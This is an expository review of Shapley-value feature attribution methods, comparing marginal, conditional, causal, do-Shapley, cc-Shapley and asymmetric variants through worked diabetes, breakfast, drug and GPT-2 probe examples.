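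This is easy to miss in the software. The SHAP documentation describes the "interventional" option for tree models as handling dependencies between features "according to the rules dictated by causal inference". In practice, the user supplies a background dataset (100 to 1,000 random cases are enough), and the program takes the missing inputs from it. The alternative, "tree_path_dependent", uses the number of training cases that went down each branch of the tree, which Sarpong and Commey say approximates the conditional average. They also note that KernelSHAP, the version for any type of model, uses the marginal rule by default.

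Janzing and colleagues consider the conditional rule a mistake. They support this with an example in which two yes-or-no features always have the same value, each is 1 half the time, and the model outputs the first. The model ignores the second feature, so its marginal Shapley value is zero, but when both features are 1, its conditional value is ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = ¼.

Their experiments add less. For linear models with simulated and real data, they took the correct attribution to be the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, and found that marginal Shapley values came closer to it than conditional ones. But this formula is the marginal Shapley value for a linear model, so the experiments show only how far the two definitions diverge on correlated data, not which is better.

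### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the purpose. Marginal values are "true to the model" because they give no credit to features the model doesn't use. Conditional values spread credit over features that carry the same information, which makes them "true to the data".

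A linear model trained on 25,535 people from a US health survey used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict death within five years. BMI was not an input, so its marginal value was zero, but it received credit under the conditional rule because it is correlated with the other features. In the same model, a larger waist and a higher systolic blood pressure both lowered the predicted risk of death. This correctly describes the model's coefficients, but it should not be taken as medical advice.

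The other two examples test which rule is more useful. For loan applicants, Chen and colleagues trained a model of the risk of default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set up to ten of them to the average, one by one. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking than the conditional one. For biology, they used real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response as the sum of 40 genes out of 1,000, plus noise. They predicted the response with a lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal one. The marginal ranking did as well when the model itself spread weight over correlated genes. That model took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

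Blood sugar is an effect of diabetes, and that reverses BMI's sign. None of the genes in the gene experiment is an effect of the simulated response, so the experiment does not show that the conditional rule is the one to use for learning about causes in the diabetes case. The conditional rule is true to the data's associations, including those that come from collider bias. Both rules give BMI a negative attribution for the heavy patient with high glucose.

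Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, similarly distinguishes explaining a model from explaining the system it models, and calls each averaging rule "the right answer to a different question". The choice of rule can greatly change a single feature's attribution. In Watson's model of how diabetes progressed in 442 patients, total cholesterol had fairly large attributions under the marginal rule among those with the worst prognosis, but almost none under the conditional rule, because it is strongly correlated with the other cholesterol measurements.

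### Patients who do not exist

Critics of marginal averaging object that it evaluates the model on combinations that never occur. In Martin and Haufe's example, it would pair a BMI of 35 with an average blood sugar of 11.25, typical of a healthy person with a BMI of 25. That blood sugar is six standard deviations below the average for healthy people with a BMI of 35. Three million training cases would almost certainly include nobody like that, so the model's output there depends on how decision trees happen to extrapolate.

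The two coins and the bell show that this can affect the sign. Consider two decision trees that predict coin B from coin A and the bell:

- Tree 1 splits on the bell first. It outputs 0 if the bell is silent. If the bell rings, it outputs ½ when coin A is heads and 1 when it is tails.
- Tree 2 splits on coin A first. It outputs ½ for heads. For tails, it outputs 1 if the bell rings and 0 if it doesn't.

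Both trees predict every possible toss correctly. They differ only when coin A is heads and the bell is silent, which is impossible. For an ordinary toss where coin A is tails and the bell is silent, the marginal attribution to coin A is +1/8 with Tree 1 and 0 with Tree 2. A third model that output 1 in the impossible case would make it −1/8. The conditional attribution is zero for all three models because it uses only tosses that can occur.

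Watson does not object to impossible inputs ("teenage grandmothers") when the goal is to find out what a model has learned, and thinks regulators may want to know how a model behaves on hypothetical cases. The coin models are different programs, so accurate descriptions of them may differ. The drawback is that an attribution for a real person can depend on a part of the program that no real person's data will ever reach.

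But this objection doesn't explain BMI's negative sign. All four kinds of patient exist in the table of 2,000, and the model is accurate for each. Marginal averaging only raises the normal-BMI group's weight to 50%, from its 16% share of people with high glucose. The conditional values use only realistic patients, and they are also negative for this patient.

A more practical complaint is that people who look at such a chart want to know about diabetes. A loan applicant needs to know how the bank's program responds to an input because the program decides the outcome, whereas a diabetes model only predicts it. The heavy patient with high glucose has a lower predicted risk than someone with a normal BMI and the same reading, but gaining weight does not prevent the disease. A correct description of the model will still mislead readers who take the sign as causal, and defenders of this view can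 only answer that such readers need a different method.

### Whether collider bias remains in the model's output

In an appendix, Martin and Haufe consider whether their criticism still holds if attributions explain the model's output instead of the disease. They add the output to the causal graph, with an arrow from every feature, and argue that collider bias remains. BMI and average blood sugar (H) both influence current glucose (G), so knowing G opens a path between BMI and H, which has an arrow to the output.

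They are right about conditional values. Once G is known, learning the patient's BMI changes which values of H are likely, and the conditional average uses those values. For the best possible predictor, the conditional values are the same as those for the disease.

The calculation of marginal values, by contrast, draws H from the whole population regardless of BMI and G, so learning one input cannot change the others, and the path stays closed. BMI's attribution is still −0.140 in the table and −28.5 in log-odds for a BMI of 30 in the published model. The collider had its effect earlier, when the model was fitted. Among patients with the same glucose reading, heavier ones are less likely to have diabetes, and training built that association into the function f. The negative sign therefore reflects a causal effect of BMI on the model's output, and the calculation itself adds no collider bias,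 but the sign is the opposite of BMI's effect on diabetes risk.

### A test inside a language model

Researchers can rarely intervene on one variable at a time in patients to check an attribution, but they can in a neural network. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, did this with GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expressed the model's internal activity as 32,768 features, only a few of which are active at a time.

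The researchers trained two probes on these features, small models that predict whether a film review is positive or negative. One was linear, with 76% accuracy, and the other was a small neural network, with 74%. They then used SHAP to give each feature an attribution for the probe's prediction. To measure causal effects, they increased one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and recorded how much this raised or lowered the model's score for "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word.

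The table shows rank correlations between scores and measured effects for 116 features. The size column uses absolute values, and the direction column uses signed values.

| Score | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | +0.26 | −0.05 |
| SHAP, neural probe | +0.28 | −0.16 |
| Weights of the linear probe | +0.10 | +0.41 |

SHAP had some success in ranking features by the size of their effects, but none in predicting the direction, where neither of its figures is statistically distinguishable from zero. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the test on ten random draws of 20 features, no result, including the correlations for size, remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. SHAP and two gradient-based methods agreed with one another far better (0.42 to 0.80 for the neural probe) than any of them agreed with the measured effects.

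The failure on direction is less damaging than it looks, because these SHAP scores are signed averages over 2,000 sentences. For the linear probe, each average equals the feature's weight times the difference between its mean in those sentences and its mean in the 100 background sentences. Both sets are random samples from the same collection, so the sign of that difference is random, which makes the sign of the average random too, whatever the sign of the weight. This would explain why the raw weights predicted direction much better.

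Attributions for single sentences are a fairer test. The researchers switched features off one at a time in 100 sentences. Among features active in a sentence, the correlation between signed attributions and effects averaged +0.14 for the linear probe and +0.09 for the neural one. These correlations are higher than those for the averaged scores, but still weak.

These weak correlations don't show that SHAP misdescribes the model it explains, because SHAP explained the probe, while the interventions measured effects in GPT-2. For the linear probe, a feature's SHAP value is exactly the change in the probe's output when that feature moves from its background mean to its actual value. The probe is related to GPT-2 roughly as the diabetes model is related to the patient. Each was trained to predict from the features it was given, and its weights need not match the effects of changing those features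 in GPT-2 or in the patient.

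## The view that context should not create importance

A doctor checking a diabetes model against medical knowledge, or a researcher looking for new risk factors in it, needs to learn about the disease as well as the model. Stefan Haufe, who co-wrote the BMI example, and various colleagues have argued since 2014 that ordinary attributions are unfit for either purpose. In their view, a feature should get no credit for an association with the target that appears only when another feature is held fixed.

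### Suppressors in regression and brain imaging

Psychologists knew about this problem long before machine learning. In 1941 Paul Horst described predictors that are independent of the target but still improve a regression, because they share noise with another predictor and the regression can subtract it. Psychologists came to call these predictors suppressors. In 1974 Anthony Conger proposed a broader definition that covers any variable that makes another more predictive when added to the regression. The weak predictor in Nickerson and Brown's example fits this definition because it raises the other predictor's coefficient.

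Martin and Haufe point out that the definitions of a suppressor in this literature partly contradict one another, and some make sense only for linear models. They instead use the causal graph to define a suppressor as any feature with a path to the target that contains a collider. BMI is a suppressor by this definition, even though it also causes diabetes directly.

Haufe and his co-authors raised the issue in 2014 for brain imaging, where researchers often train a linear model to predict something from many recording channels and then draw the model's weights as a map of the brain. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) repeats the simplest version of the argument. One channel records a signal plus a disturbance, x₁ = s + d, and the other records only the disturbance, x₂ = d. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal exactly,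 with weights of 1 and −1. A map of these weights shows both locations as equally important, although the second channel contains none of the signal.

The 2014 remedy from Haufe and his co-authors was to replace each weight with the covariance between that channel and the model's output. They call the result an activation pattern. Here the output is s, so the first channel gets the variance of s, and the second gets the covariance of d and s, which is zero. Brain researchers still use activation patterns, with some caution about signs. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, a study of magnetic brain recordings, considers only the size of each value, because class labels and correlations between sources can still affect the sign.

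In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2022) extended the criticism from the weights of linear models to explainable AI (XAI) methods in general. In their example, a disease is equally common in men and women, but the normal level of its marker differs by sex. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex, so it needs sex as an input. A clinician who sees that sex influenced the diagnosis may wrongly conclude that sex is a risk factor.

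To test the methods, Wilming and his co-authors trained linear classifiers on synthetic images where they knew which pixels were related to the target. SHAP also gave importance to unrelated pixels, and so did LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model around it.

### The statistical association property

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) complain that developers of explanation methods rarely define what a correct explanation would be. They propose a minimum requirement, the statistical association property:

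feature X receives nonzero importance ⇒ X and Y are statistically dependent

A feature that is independent of the target must therefore get zero attribution. Haufe and colleagues argue that anyone who uses attributions to check a model or choose a treatment already assumes this.

Most popular methods lack the property. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, proved this with a problem that has only two features:

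x₁ = y + e₁

x₂ = e₂

The target y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and e₁ and e₂ are normally distributed noise with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The feature x₂ is independent of y, but the best linear classifier uses it to cancel noise in x₁. Its weights are in the ratio 1 to −k, where k = c·s₁/s₂. Apart from a common scale factor, several methods give x₂ these scores when c is not zero:

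| Method | Score for the suppressor x₂ |
|---|---|
| Weights, gradients and LIME | −k |
| Marginal Shapley values | −k·x₂ |
| Conditional Shapley values | −½k·x₂, plus a term that depends on x₁ |
| Permutation importance (accuracy lost by shuffling the values of x₂) | positive |
| Activation patterns | 0 |
| M-plots (average output among cases with the same x₂) | 0 |

The methods that give zero relate the output to x₂ without holding x₁ fixed. Shapley values can also give zero if they divide up the explained variance of a single fitted model instead of its prediction. But if the analyst trains a new model for each context, the suppressor gets a negative share. Martin and Haufe warn that the zero attribution holds only for this problem and this shortcut.

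Keeping only the highest-ranked features doesn't help, because the suppressor can rank highest. With c = 0.8 and three times as much noise in x₁ as in x₂, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times that of the informative feature. A common test of explanations, which removes the highest-ranked features and checks whether the model gets worse, doesn't detect the error either. Removing the suppressor, x₂, does make the model worse, so an explanation that highlights x₂ passes.

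BMI's negative attribution is consistent with the statistical association property. BMI is associated with diabetes in the whole population, so any score, positive or negative, is allowed under the property. Haufe and colleagues call the property necessary but not sufficient, and ruling out BMI's negative score requires a stricter rule.

### The breakfast example

The property does apply to the carbohydrates (C) in the breakfast example, where the glucose reading is G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. C averages 60 g with a standard deviation of 25, and 15% of patients have diabetes whatever they ate. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of diabetes given both features are

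0.4(G − 0.4C) − 42 + ln(0.15/0.85) = 0.4G − 0.16C − 43.7

Suppose three patients all have a reading of 130. A doctor who doesn't know what they ate would give each a 17.7% chance of diabetes. Breakfast changes this considerably:

| Carbohydrates | Average reading without diabetes | Average reading with diabetes | Probability of diabetes at G = 130 | Attribution to C | Attribution to G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
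| 10 g | 89 | 129 | 0.999 | +0.41 | +0.44 |
| 60 g | 109 | 149 | 0.21 | +0.02 | +0.04 |
| 110 g | 129 | 169 | 0.0001 | −0.09 | −0.06 |

A reading of 130 is typical for a diabetic after a small breakfast and for a healthy person after a large one. C is unrelated to diabetes, so it contributes nothing in the empty context. Its whole attribution comes from the other context, where the doctor already knows G. For the first patient, this is ½(0.999 − 0.177) = +0.41.

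In one sense the model does not use C, though a defender of the negative attribution would say it does. The prediction depends only on G − 0.4C, which equals 85 + 40Y + noise, so the effect of breakfast cancels out. Patients who ate a lot and patients who ate little get the same spread of predictions. Eating more would not lower anyone's predicted risk either, because the glucose reading would rise along with C. Increasing C lowers the prediction only if someone edits its recorded value and leaves the glucose reading unchanged.

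Haufe and colleagues use a similar example to question what it means for a model to base a decision on a feature. A hiring model may put weight on a protected attribute, such as sex, to remove that attribute's influence from its other inputs. An auditor who looked only at the attributions could reject the model for a bias it doesn't have.

This is a good argument for the auditor, but the clinic needs accurate diagnoses. When C is unknown, the average readings of people with and without diabetes are 2.8 standard deviations apart. Subtracting the effect of breakfast increases the gap to 4. If the clinic stopped asking about breakfast because its score was zero, its diagnoses would get worse. Under this view, then, a model may still need a feature that has zero importance.

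It is also unclear how much this matters outside constructed examples. Haufe and colleagues write that suppressors occur widely in real data. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* more cautiously says that the effect of suppressors on explanations in practice is "hard to estimate" and may vary considerably between fields.

### Scoring one feature at a time

The simplest way to stop context from creating importance is to use no context. The score is then the first term of the Shapley formula by itself:

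I_∅(X) = E[Y | X] − E[Y]

This is zero for breakfast and positive for a high BMI. Two recent methods build on the same idea.

*Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) deals with generalized additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature. Analysts often read these curves as explanations. The log-odds in the breakfast example are a sum of this kind, with the curves 0.4G and −0.16C, so the curve for breakfast slopes downwards. The paper introduces PatternGAM, which keeps the shape of each curve but fits each one to the target separately, using a logistic regression that multiplies the curve by a coefficient b and adds a constant.

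For breakfast, b is zero and the curve becomes flat. In the published BMI model, the curve for BMI is −0.7B − 0.1B², which falls as BMI rises. The risk of diabetes rises with BMI, so b is negative and flips the curve to rise as well. In slides from March 2026, Clark and colleagues call such a feature a "negative suppressor", meaning that it is somewhat informative but the model uses it in the opposite direction. They found one in a model that predicts deaths from hospital records.

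Gjølbye and colleagues extend activation patterns to other non-linear models. Their method, PatternLocal, first fits a linear model to the predictions around one case, as LIME does. It then calculates the covariance between each feature and the linear model's output, giving more weight to training cases near that case.

They tested PatternLocal on sets of 40,000 synthetic images, in which neural networks had to recognise Tetris shapes against a noisy background. In the two non-linear tasks, PatternLocal generally placed importance closer to the shapes than other explanation methods did. But when the shapes could move and rotate and the noise was smooth, simple edge-detection filters did as well or better.

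An explanation that ignores context misses features that matter only in combination. Let X₁ and X₂ be fair coins with values 0 and 1, and let Y be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Learning the value of one coin leaves the probability that Y = 1 at ½, so both one-feature scores are zero, yet the two coins together determine Y. Ordinary Shapley values reflect this joint effect. If the coins differ, each coin gets ½ · 0 + ½(1 − ½) = +¼.

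Martin and Haufe try to make this point with the product Y = X₁X₂ of two such coins, but their example is wrong as printed because it gives both one-feature scores as zero. The average of Y is ¼, and it becomes ½ if X₁ = 1 and 0 if X₁ = 0, so the score is +¼ or −¼. The example would work if the coins had the values −1 and +1, which would make the product another form of exclusive-or.

Exclusive-or is also a problem for the statistical association property. Each coin on its own is independent of Y, so the property, taken literally, requires a score of zero for both. But when Gjølbye and colleagues applied PatternLocal to an exclusive-or of two noisy signals, with a suppressor x₃ as a third feature, it gave importance to both signals and almost none to x₃. The signals keep their importance because, near any one case, changing either signal changes the output.

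The neighbourhood can't be too small, though. The proof that x₃ gets exactly zero importance uses covariances from the whole population. In a very narrow neighbourhood the features are almost uncorrelated, so PatternLocal returns roughly the weights of the local linear model, and x₃ becomes important again.

### Setting the context instead of observing it

Martin and Haufe's cc-Shapley value, short for "causal context Shapley", keeps the other features but sets them by intervention:

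I_do(S)(X) = E[Y | X, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

φ_cc(X) = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · I_do(S)(X)

The weights are the same as in the ordinary Shapley value. X remains an observation, which is essential in anti-causal prediction, where the features are effects of the target, because setting a patient's glucose by hand would give no information about whether the patient has diabetes. A formula that also intervenes on X, such as do-Shapley, therefore gives both features in the breakfast example a value of zero.

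Collider bias arises when someone observes a collider or one of its effects. Intervening on S removes every arrow into the variables in S, so none of them can be a collider or an effect of one, since either would need an incoming arrow. Setting a variable in S that is in the middle of a chain or fork blocks the path, just as observing it would.

Martin and Haufe use this to derive a version of the statistical association property (their Proposition 3.2). If every path between X and Y is blocked when no variables are conditioned on, interventions on the context cannot open any of these paths, so X and Y stay independent under do(S). Every term in the sum is then zero, so the cc-Shapley value is also zero.

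The proposition is about paths in the graph, while the original property is about independence in the data. The two agree only if the graph is "faithful", meaning that every independence in the data comes from blocked paths. The exclusive-or graph is not faithful, because both coins have arrows to Y yet each alone is independent of it. The cc-Shapley value of each coin is +¼ or −¼, the same as its ordinary value. These values violate the original property, but they are more useful than the zeros it would require.

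Two lemmas simplify the calculation. Lemma 3.3 shows that setting a context S makes no difference if S affects neither X nor Y, directly or through other variables, so I_do(S)(X) = I_∅(X). Lemma 3.4 gives two conditions under which setting the context is equivalent to observing it, so that I_do(S)(X) = I_S(X). One is that no open path to X or Y starts with an arrow into S. The other is that Y causes neither X nor any variable in S, and no other variable causes both Y and either X or a variable in S.

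In the breakfast example, the glucose reading affects neither breakfast nor diabetes, so by Lemma 3.3 the contribution of C in the context of G equals its contribution alone, which is zero. Nothing in the graph causes breakfast, so by Lemma 3.4 the contribution of G in the context of C is the same as before. All three patients now get a value of 0 for C, and their values for G remain +0.44, +0.04 and −0.06. Knowing what a patient ate still makes the reading more informative, but this gain is attributed to the reading.

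The BMI model works out just as neatly. Neither blood measurement affects BMI or diabetes, so Lemma 3.3 applies to all the contexts, and every term equals I_∅(B). Since the weights add up to 1,

φ_cc(B) = P(Y = 1 | B) − P(Y = 1)

A BMI of 30 gets an attribution of about 0.18 − 0.13 = +0.05, whatever the patient's blood test results. For the person without diabetes who has a BMI of 36, the attribution rises from its ordinary value of about −0.14 to about +0.16.

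Clark and colleagues describe this result on their slides as "like a univariate fit". For BMI it is exactly a univariate fit, so a doctor could get the same numbers by plotting diabetes against BMI. The causal graph adds a reason to leave out the blood tests. The more elaborate calculation matters only for features that some of the context affects, such as glucose.

When neither lemma applies, Martin and Haufe simulate the intervention. Their algorithm starts from a structural causal model and has four steps:

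1. Draw values for the features in S from their usual joint distribution, ignoring their causes.
2. Generate X and Y from the remaining equations.
3. Train one model to predict Y from S, and another to predict Y from S and X.
4. Subtract the first prediction from the second to get I_do(S)(X).

The distribution in the first step does not affect the answer as long as it covers the values of interest, because the intervention fixes S at a particular value.

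### Random models and protein data

Martin and Haufe tested the effect of intervening on the context in 3,000 random linear causal models, each with eight features and a target. Each pair of variables had a 0.8 probability of being connected by an arrow. They calculated three regression coefficients for one feature, X₁: one without context, one with a second feature X₂ observed, and one with X₂ set by intervention. They also estimated how much of the connection through X₂ ran along paths on which X₂ was a collider. When nearly all of the connection ran along such paths, observing X₂ usually moved the coefficient of X₁ far from its value without context, whereas setting X₂ left it unchanged.

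The theory predicts this. More surprisingly, Martin and Haufe recovered the causal graphs from the simulated data, using an algorithm called DirectLiNGAM, rather than supplying them. But that algorithm requires linear equations and non-normal noise, and the random models were designed to have both.

The real data come from Karen Sachs and others, who measured proteins in human immune cells in 2005. Martin and Haufe used eight of the proteins, whose causal graph is known, and coded each concentration as 0, 1 or 2. The target was the protein PKA. They trained a classifier to predict each protein from its direct causes, used these classifiers as the equations of a structural causal model, simulated 10,000 cases from the model, and computed attributions for those cases.

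The methods differed most for the proteins PKC and P38. On its own, PKC had a slight positive association with PKA, but its ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative. Its cc-Shapley values kept the slight positive relation. Several cases with high P38 also had negative ordinary Shapley values, and the cc-Shapley values were again closer to the one-feature scores. For a third protein, Jnk, all the methods gave similar results.

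Ordinary Shapley values can therefore differ from one-feature associations in a model fitted to real measurements. This does not establish whether the cc-Shapley signs are correct, because the simulated cells follow the graph that Martin and Haufe assumed, and they used the one-feature score as their standard of comparison. Some of the original data come from experiments that manipulated individual proteins. Martin and Haufe accounted for this when they fitted the equations, but they did not compare the attributions with the measured effects of those manipulations.

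### What the method gives up

cc-Shapley values do not add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. The patient who ate 10 g of carbohydrates has values of 0 and +0.44, but a predicted risk 0.85 above average. In the table of 2,000 patients, a heavy patient with high glucose gets +0.05 for BMI and +0.189 for glucose. These add up to 0.239, when the prediction is only 0.172 above average. The scores therefore cannot serve as a breakdown of a prediction.

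Martin and Haufe accept this loss of efficiency as a consequence of treating the studied feature differently from its context. The loss also weakens the case for the weights. Shapley's proof that the Shapley value is the only fair division, which Lundberg and Lee carried over to model explanations, assumes efficiency, so it does not cover cc-Shapley values. Martin and Haufe justify the weights only by the random ordering, as a neutral way to choose a context.

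The causal graph is a more demanding requirement. The same data give a different answer if an analyst draws glucose as a cause of both BMI and diabetes. Glucose then has no incoming arrows, so setting it is equivalent to observing it, and the heavy patient's value for BMI returns from +0.05 to −0.017. Martin and Haufe also assume that no unmeasured variable affects two of the measured ones, and they admit that independent noise is usually an oversimplification. They did not try the method on images, where a pixel has no fixed meaning from one picture to the next.

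Computing time also grows quickly, because each of n features has 2ⁿ⁻¹ contexts and each context requires two trained models. Each feature has 128 contexts when there are eight features and 524,288 when there are twenty. Faster approximations exist for related methods, but Martin and Haufe did not test them.

Even with the right causal graph and unlimited computing time, the sign of a cc-Shapley value can't be read as the direction of a causal effect. The formula conditions on X instead of intervening on it, so the value still includes any association that comes from a common cause of X and Y.

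Suppose half the patients in a hospital are severely ill and half are mildly ill, and doctors give a drug to 90% of the severe cases but only 10% of the mild ones. The drug lowers the risk of death from 60% to 50% in severe cases and from 10% to 5% in mild ones. Because the drug goes mostly to the sickest patients, 45.5% of those who take it die, compared with 15% of those who don't. The death rate across all patients is 30.25%.

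A model predicts death from two features, severity and the drug. Severity has no causes in this graph, so by Lemma 3.4 setting it is equivalent to observing it. Among severe cases as a whole, 51% die. The cc-Shapley value of the drug for a severely ill patient who takes it is therefore

½(0.455 − 0.3025) + ½(0.50 − 0.51) = +0.07

The other patients' values follow in the same way:

| Patient | Risk of death | Risk with the opposite treatment | cc-Shapley value of the drug feature |
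|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, takes the drug | 50% | 60% | +0.07 |
| Severe, no drug | 60% | 50% | −0.03 |
| Mild, takes the drug | 5% | 10% | +0.05 |
| Mild, no drug | 10% | 5% | −0.07 |

Giving the drug to all patients would lower the death rate to 27.5%, and withholding it from all of them would raise the rate to 35%. Yet everyone who takes the drug gets a positive value and everyone else gets a negative one, as if the drug were dangerous. The context in this example contains no collider for the method to correct. In the BMI model, the positive sign matches the causal effect, but only because nothing in that model influences both BMI and diabetes.

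## The view that attributions should measure causal influence

The cc-Shapley formula gives the drug in the hospital example the wrong sign because it uses only observations of who takes the drug. The obvious repair is to set the drug by intervention as well. If every patient took it, the death rate would fall from 30.25% to 27.5%, and if every severe case took it, the rate among severe cases would fall from 51% to 50%. The average of these two changes is −0.02, so the drug now gets a negative value for a severely ill patient who takes it. The sign is also right for the other three kinds of patient: +0.07 for severe cases without the drug, −0.04 for mild cases with it and +0.03 for mild cases without it.

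Anyone who wants to act on an explanation needs attributions that measure causal influence, and several groups have built interventions into the Shapley value to provide them. These groups disagree about whether to measure a feature's effect on the disease or on the model's prediction, and for BMI the two effects can have opposite signs.

### Measuring the effect on the disease

Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, proposed the formula that repairs the drug example. They call the result the do-Shapley value:

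φ_do(X) = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( E[Y | do(X, S)] − E[Y | do(S)] )

(Martin and Haufe misprint the subtracted term as E[Y | do(X)] in their appendix.) Y is the real outcome. In one of Jung and colleagues' examples, Y is whether customers stay with a video streaming company, which no program can compute from the features.

They prove that only this formula meets four conditions. The values must add up to the effect of setting all the features at once. A feature that makes no difference to the outcome in any context must get zero. Features with the same effects must get the same value. And for any subset of features, their values must add up as closely as possible to the effect of setting that subset.

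Take the heavy patient with high glucose from the table of 2,000, where BMI affects diabetes and both affect glucose. If everyone had a high BMI, 20% would have diabetes. Setting everyone's glucose to high would leave the rate at 15%, because glucose is an effect of diabetes in this graph. Setting both would give 20%. The do-Shapley values are therefore:

BMI: ½(0.200 − 0.150) + ½(0.200 − 0.150) = +0.050

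Glucose: ½(0.150 − 0.150) + ½(0.200 − 0.200) = 0

A high BMI raises the risk by 10 percentage points compared with a normal one. The attribution is only half that because it compares the patient with a population in which half the people have a high BMI.

### Measuring the effect on the model's output

*Causal Shapley Values* keeps the formula but replaces the disease with the model's output f:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

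Marginal Shapley values also come from intervening on inputs, but those interventions leave the other inputs unchanged. On the causal view, the features outside S respond as they would in the real world, so raising BMI also raises glucose.

The paper supports this rule with a model of bicycle rentals in Washington. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13 degrees, which is cool for October and warm for December. The model predicted just over 6,000 rentals for each day. Marginal Shapley values explain both predictions in nearly the same way, almost entirely by temperature. Causal Shapley values treat the season as a cause of the weather and divide the credit between season and temperature, so their explanations for the two days differ.

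For the heavy patient with high glucose, the average output is 0.200 after do(BMI = high), because glucose follows BMI. After do(glucose = high) it is 0.581, because changing the glucose reading does not change anyone's BMI, and half the population is heavy. The causal Shapley values are:

BMI: ½(0.200 − 0.150) + ½(0.322 − 0.581) = −0.105

Glucose: ½(0.581 − 0.150) + ½(0.322 − 0.200) = +0.277

BMI's attribution is negative again. *Causal Shapley Values* also shows how to split each attribution into a direct effect and an indirect effect that passes through other features. For BMI, the direct effect is −0.140, which is the marginal Shapley value, and the indirect effect, through glucose, is only +0.035.

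The interventions here are correct, but, as with marginal values, they act on a model that learned the collider bias in training. Martin and Haufe found the same problem in their breakfast example, where carbohydrates still have negative relevance under causal Shapley values.

This does not arise in the bicycle model because season and temperature both affect rentals. Causal Shapley and do-Shapley values are the same when the target comes last in the causal order, no unmeasured variable affects both the target and the features, and the model predicts perfectly. The diabetes model does not meet the first condition when glucose is an input.

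For this patient, the do-Shapley value and the causal Shapley value differ in sign. Published terminology makes this difference easy to overlook. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) write in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* that the do-Shapley value is "also referred to as the causal Shapley value".

### Restricting the order of the features

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, use causal knowledge without any interventions. They keep the conditional averages but count only the orderings in which known causes come before their effects. BMI then always comes before glucose, which leaves one ordering and no need to average:

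BMI: 0.200 − 0.150 = +0.050

Glucose: 0.322 − 0.200 = +0.122

Asymmetric Shapley values explain the model's prediction. They satisfy efficiency but not symmetry, the condition that equally informative features get equal credit. In a model that predicts income from census data, Frye and colleagues placed age, sex, race and native country before features such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it predicts many of the later features.

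BMI's positive sign depends on the choice of ordering. Frye and colleagues also describe a version that puts effects before their causes, for analysts who want to emphasise immediate causes. With glucose first, the same patient's attributions are −0.083 for BMI and +0.255 for glucose.

Asymmetric Shapley values can also change when the analyst adds a causal arrow that has no effect. If a model predicts the exclusive-or of two fair coins and the output is 1, each coin has an ordinary Shapley value of ¼. *Causal Shapley Values* points out that if the analyst declares one coin a cause of the other, with an effect of zero, the asymmetric values become 0 and ½.

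Martin and Haufe raise a different objection, about diagnosis. Suppose diabetes raises blood sugar, and blood sugar alone determines how much sugar a urine test finds. Blood sugar comes first in the causal order, and once it is known, the urine test adds no information about diabetes. The urine test therefore gets an attribution of zero, although by itself it is a useful sign of the disease. If the causal arrows ran the other way, from urine to blood to diabetes, the urine test would come first and get a nonzero attribution.

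### Seven attributions for one patient

The table compares these three definitions with the four from earlier sections, all for the heavy patient with high glucose. The model's prediction for this patient is 0.172 above average.

| Definition | What it explains | BMI | Glucose | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional Shapley | the model, or the disease if the model is perfect | −0.017 | +0.189 | 0.172 |
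| Marginal Shapley | the model | −0.140 | +0.312 | 0.172 |
| Causal Shapley | the model | −0.105 | +0.277 | 0.172 |
| Asymmetric Shapley, causes first | the model | +0.050 | +0.122 | 0.172 |
| do-Shapley | the disease | +0.050 | 0 | 0.050 |
| cc-Shapley | the disease | +0.050 | +0.189 | 0.239 |
| One feature at a time | the disease | +0.050 | +0.255 | 0.305 |

The attributions in the first four rows are efficient in the usual sense. The do-Shapley values instead add up to the 5-point rise in diabetes if everyone had this patient's BMI and glucose. The totals in the last two rows have no such meaning.

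A reader can't tell from the word "causal" in a method's name whether the sign of BMI's attribution will match BMI's effect on diabetes. Causal Shapley values give BMI a more negative attribution than conditional Shapley values, which use no causal knowledge.

The four methods that give BMI +0.050 agree because each reduces to BMI's contribution when nothing else is known, which in this graph equals a causal effect. But their values for glucose differ, ranging from 0 to +0.255, so an analyst who chose among them by checking that BMI had the expected sign would still have to decide what the glucose score should mean.

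### Is zero the right score for glucose?

Glucose is the better predictor of the two. A doctor who asks why the model flagged this patient needs to know about the blood test, but do-Shapley values leave it out. They account for a rise of 5 percentage points, although the prediction is 17 points above average.

The problem is worse when no input causes the disease, as in the breakfast example. Every do-Shapley value is then zero, so the explanation is blank, which is Martin and Haufe's objection to the method.

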